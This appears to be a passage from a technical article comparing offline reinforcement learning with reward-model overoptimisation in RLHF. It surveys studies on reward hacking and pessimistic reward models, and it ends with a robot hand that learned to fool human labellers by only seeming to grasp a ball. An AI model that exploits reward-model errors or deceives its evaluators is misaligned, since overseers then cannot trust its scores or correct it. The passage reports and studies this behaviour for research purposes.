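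Part of the failure came from how these methods trained their policies. Combining the learned model from MOPO with ReBRAC's policy training beat the earlier model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. The researchers also created TD3-AWR by replacing ReBRAC's cloning term with the advantage-weighted version from IQL. TD3-AWR did better than ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and worse at every budget on one. They chose this combination after seeing which algorithms led on the same nine datasets, so its margin on new tasks could be smaller.

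The protocol doesn't count all past tuning either, because it takes its hyperparameter ranges from the original papers, whose researchers had often already used D4RL to find values that work.

### Policies that look better than they are

Some of the curves dipped as the number of episodes grew, even though more testing should lead to better choices. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call distractor policies. Among the ReBRAC policies trained on Hopper medium, one group had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum.

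Suppose five of the eight candidates always return 100. The other three are distractors that return 110 in 40% of episodes and 60 otherwise, so they average 80. If the operator runs one test episode and selects the policy just tested, it is a distractor with probability 3/8, and the expected true return is 92.5. If the operator instead tests each policy for one episode, a distractor looks best whenever any of the three returns 110, which has a probability of 78%. The expected true return then falls to about 84. Only repeated tests of the same policies reveal the distractors' lower average.

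The dip was larger with more candidates because each one adds another chance of a lucky episode. An operator with very few trials should therefore test each policy on a short list several times instead of testing a long list once. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's protocol cannot show this effect because it assumes that each policy's true value is known after testing.

### Data that resembles human demonstrations

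Even with a fair tuning budget, benchmark data may not resemble what a robot operator would record. Scripted controllers and trained agents often push motors to their limits or rely on random noise for variety, while people move smoothly, follow a plan for some time, and solve the same task in several ways. In October 2026, Park and Levine released OCBench, whose scripts imitate these human behaviors.

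OCBench has 28 robot-arm tasks, including stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi. Each of its scripts draws random waypoints for the stages of a task, such as grasping, lifting and carrying, and joins them with smooth curves. The script varies the grasp, speed and overall strategy, and sometimes includes a mistake and a recovery. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can train on a constant supply of new data. Researchers can therefore tell whether a failure comes from having too little data.

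Park and Levine used it to reproduce four puzzles that researchers had reported from real robots and cars.

Two findings described earlier come from this benchmark. Success need not fall as held-out loss rises, and clones can do slightly worse with more demonstrations. On a two-block task, the final clone did substantially better than the one with the lowest held-out loss, so overfitting can help. The disadvantage of more demonstrations held across four independently drawn datasets of each size and remained with networks four times larger, and its cause is unknown.

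Committing to several actions at once can be essential. A policy that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely on two tasks, even with unlimited data, while a policy that chose 25 actions at once (half a second of movement) succeeded. Choosing more often may give errors more chances to build up. But a policy that chose every action separately, based on the state from a random number of steps earlier (0 to 9), also did well, though not as well as the 25-action policy. The current state may also not reveal which plan the demonstrator was following. When the scripted demonstrator drew a new plan at every step, the gap between choosing one action and choosing several shrank but did not close, so both causes may contribute. Giving the policy its recent history lowered its prediction error but could reduce its success.

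**Networks have to be very large.** Success rates kept rising as networks grew to about 500 million parameters, even though the policies received exact positions instead of images. Networks for D4RL and OGBench typically have about half a million parameters.

Multiplying the position inputs by 0.1 or 10 leaves their information unchanged and barely affected the training or held-out loss, but success rates differed widely between scales. Error on the states the policy reached in use predicted success better than error on held-out demonstrations did.

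These results cast doubt on conclusions about policy design drawn from older scripted data. On simple block tasks in OGBench and in the machine-generated data of Mandlekar and colleagues, single-action policies performed much closer to policies that choose several actions at a time, and small networks were enough. Many offline comparisons on D4RL and OGBench use small single-action policies, so their rankings, including that of the cloning baseline, may not hold for human demonstrations.

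The usual advice to collect noisy data also needs testing on human-like data. In OGBench, success on a one-cube task fell from 99% to 6% when Park and colleagues removed the random noise from the scripted expert's actions. Human demonstrations are narrow and lack this kind of noise, so methods that depend on it may do much worse on them.

Park and Levine did not test this, because they trained policies only by behavioral cloning and left reinforcement learning to later work. OCBench results therefore do not yet show whether extrapolation error is worse on such data, which form of pessimism handles it best, or whether value learning keeps its advantage over cloning. The benchmark does include what a study of these questions would need, such as labelled mistakes and demonstrations whose speeds differ by a factor of two. Its data is scripted, so any findings would also need checking on recordings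 of people.

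## The same failure when optimising other learned proxies

Protein design can fail in the same way as offline reinforcement learning. Suppose a laboratory has measured how well a few thousand variants of a protein work. It fits a neural network to predict the measurement from the sequence, then searches for the sequence with the highest prediction. The search tends to end at a sequence unlike any in the data, where the prediction is far too high. This problem has no states or series of decisions, but like offline reinforcement learning it involves a model fitted to a fixed dataset and a search that favours inputs the model overrates.

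Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, adapted conservative Q-learning (CQL) to such design problems. During training, they take recorded designs and change each one in 50 small steps, always in the direction that raises the model's prediction. This produces the kind of design that a search would find. The model then trains on

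loss = α × [average prediction for the altered designs − average prediction for recorded designs] + ½ × average of (prediction − measurement)²

This is CQL's loss with a measurement in place of the Bellman target, which makes the pessimism easier to control. The measurement doesn't depend on another prediction, so the underestimate does not build up over many steps as it does in CQL. The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions. The method came first on four of seven tasks, which included proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. One penalty setting worked for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones.

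### Training a language model against a reward model

Developers of language models often train them on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. An initial model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. A reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Under the usual formula, people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))), so a lead of one point means they choose a about 73% of the time.
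4. Further training makes the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Training on preferences |
|---|---|
| Critic | Reward model |
| Behaviour policy | Initial model, if it wrote the labelled answers |
| Out-of-distribution action | An answer unlike those people compared |
| Policy constraint | A penalty on the KL divergence from the initial model |
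| Ensemble of critics | Ensemble of reward models |

Step 4 is not strictly offline, because the language model generates new answers throughout. But nobody labels those answers, so the reward model's mistakes go uncorrected, as an offline critic's do.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimising against a learned reward model. In place of human labellers, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

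They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 successfully.

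Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 2 above average. The expected true score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from answers outside the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and the language model would write far too much.

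Some newer methods train the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements serve as the true score.

### Staying where the reward model is reliable

The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. A policy constraint does more in offline reinforcement learning, because it also keeps inflated values out of the critic's targets.

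In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliar answers are the problem. They trained the reward model to predict the next token in its preference data as well as the score, and counted an answer as supported if this predictor ruled out none of its tokens. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers but only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

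Their method gives the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves other tokens' values unchanged, which is the kind of support constraint BEAR was meant to apply. It reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of reward model, and it kept improving at distances from the initial model where the KL penalty had failed. Ensembles of four reward models did not reliably prevent overoptimisation. The proofs assume that unsupported tokens have zero probability, but a language model never assigns a probability of zero, so in practice the method needs a probability cut-off.

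More labels on similar answers may not help if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences. Suppose x measures how much longer an answer is than usual, and its true value is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The reward model can only fit a straight line. On answers spread evenly around x = 0, the best line has a slope of 2, however many labels there are, so the language model keeps writing longer answers even though the true value has fallen to −3 by x = 3. A line fitted to answers spread evenly around x = 1.5 would have a slope of −1 and would push the length back down.

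Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this point in general form and try to correct the problem without new labels. They pause training, refit the reward model with more weight on the old answers that the current language model is likely to write, then resume training. They also measure the KL penalty from the current model instead of the initial one. On a summarisation task, the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs.

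The reweighting may not explain most of the gain. Importance weights are as noisy over the many tokens of an answer as over a long trajectory, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 500,000 into 1.013. In a separate test with one run per version, ordinary training scored 59.6%, moving the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came without refitting the reward model. Simply weakening the KL penalty did not match the full method.

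### Pessimistic scores

A reward model can itself be pessimistic, as a critic can. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

[average score of the best of n answers − average score of reference answers] + β × error on the human comparisons

where the reward model itself picks the best of the n answers. Scores fall for whatever answers the current reward model would choose, unless the human comparisons support those scores. A larger β means less pessimism here, because it gives more weight to the data. Under standard assumptions, the result is comparable to that of best-of-n sampling with any other reward model whose choices the data covers, which is the same kind of guarantee that pessimism gives in offline reinforcement learning.

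On the summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers then trained a language model against the pessimistic scores without a KL penalty. It moved far from the initial model, but they report no reward hacking, meaning that it did not raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. It generally performed as well as or better than the leading methods they tested. This is good evidence that the KL penalty is not always necessary, but it comes from summaries and film reviews, which are short and fairly uniform.

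In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) add pessimism only when the model picks an answer. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. The network does this badly for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model chooses among 512 candidates.

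| Selection rule | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With fewer candidates, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%, so extra candidates made it worse on every task. The penalty prevented most of this decline, although the small network was trained only on GSM8K answers.

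In the bottom row, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model did best on two of the three tasks and was less than a point behind on GSM8K. Offline agents similarly did well with all their rewards set to zero. On these tasks, most of the benefit comes from staying close to what the language model usually writes, and the reward model adds little or makes the results worse.

### A result that points the other way

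Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative offline training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on recorded preferences with one of the direct methods, at three strengths of conservatism. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. To measure the damage, they divided the reward models' score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second from the first, and summed the positive gaps. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

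Their explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of answers, which pushes them outside the reward models' data, where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit. Their own measurements contradict most of this:

| Step in the explanation | Measurement, from least to most conservative |
|---|---|
| The range of answers narrows | Entropy stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 |
| Answers leave the reward models' data | Distance from that data fell from 0.175 to 0.163 |
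| The reward models disagree more | Disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the distances went in the opposite direction, but they repeat their original explanation in the conclusion. In the appendix, they also derive that entropy rises with conservatism, which is the opposite of the proposition they set out to prove.

The damage figures are doubtful too. The gap for the least conservative version fell as low as −3 million. The formula gives that value if the starting accuracy was 0 and the later accuracy about 36%, because it then divides by roughly one ten-millionth. Only positive gaps count as damage, so this version may look safe because of that near-zero divisor. The second-stage penalty was also stronger for versions trained more conservatively in the first stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training. Three versions would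 fall in this order by chance one time in six.

A narrower concern is still reasonable, because the reward models were trained on general chat preferences and then used to score maths answers. Staying close to an initial model gives no protection if the reward model was never accurate on outputs like that model's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reward model that scores whole answers does not bootstrap. Suppose such a model fitted the line from the earlier self-loop example to the one recorded reward. If the true reward for the policy's chosen action is also 1, the model overrates that action by 0.05 however long the policy trains, whereas Q-learning with the same line diverged.

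Many of these training methods use a critic that bootstraps from one token to the next, and Dai and colleagues' method works through one. But this critic learns from answers that the current language model has just written and the reward model has just scored, so new scores keep correcting it. Offline reinforcement learning remedies that clean up or shorten the chain of bootstrapped targets, such as in-sample learning and multi-step returns, therefore do not fix errors in the reward model. Support constraints and pessimistic scores still help because they discourage choosing unfamiliar inputs.

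Covering every input does not help if the proxy is wrong about familiar ones. Suppose people rate three kinds of answer, and the ratings are exact averages over unlimited data:

| Answer | True usefulness | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and plain | 1 | 1 |
| Confident but flawed | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A model that chooses among the answers at random achieves an average true usefulness of 0.47. If it chooses each answer with probability proportional to exp(2 × rating), the average is 0.61, and if it always chooses the highest-rated answer, the average is 0.4. True usefulness rises and then falls as the model favours highly rated answers more strongly, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but here no answer is out of distribution.

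Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in small environments whose rules the program knew exactly, so missing data played no part. They paired true rewards with imperfect proxies and optimised the proxies increasingly hard. In 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, the true return rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically. A policy's return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimising the proxy first moves the policy in a direction that also improves the true return. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true return. They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. This gives some justification for the KL penalty, which resembles early stopping.

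A low average error on the data does not guarantee a good policy either. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough expected error ensures a good policy, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions still allow a very bad one. Penalising departures from the initial policy does not remove the problem. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of answer by 5 points and is right about everything else. If that answer makes up 0.1% of the data, it adds only 0.005 to the average error. Yet a set of 1,000 candidates drawn from the same distribution includes such an answer 63% of the time, and when it does, the reward model will probably pick it.

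### What more labels change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the true quality of answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the allowed KL divergence from the initial model, and p the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. Whatever the training method,

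expected gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.3σ, 300,000 support 4.2σ and 3 million support 4.7σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the bound also suggests optimising no further than a KL divergence of about 8.7, because a larger divergence cannot raise the limit on the gain and leaves more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

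Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to distinguish. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. They found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have.

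All of these comparisons predate the optimisation. Labelling the current model's answers helps in the same way that new experience helps an online agent, because people can mark down answers that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model trained before each, raises the gold score by β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives 3.1 and four rounds give 7.3. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail at some point, because it implies that ever shorter rounds would bring unlimited gains.

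New labels only bring the reward model closer to the labellers' judgement, which can itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues point to a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The hand fooled the people giving feedback, so more comparisons from them would have taught the reward model to give the trick high scores more reliably.
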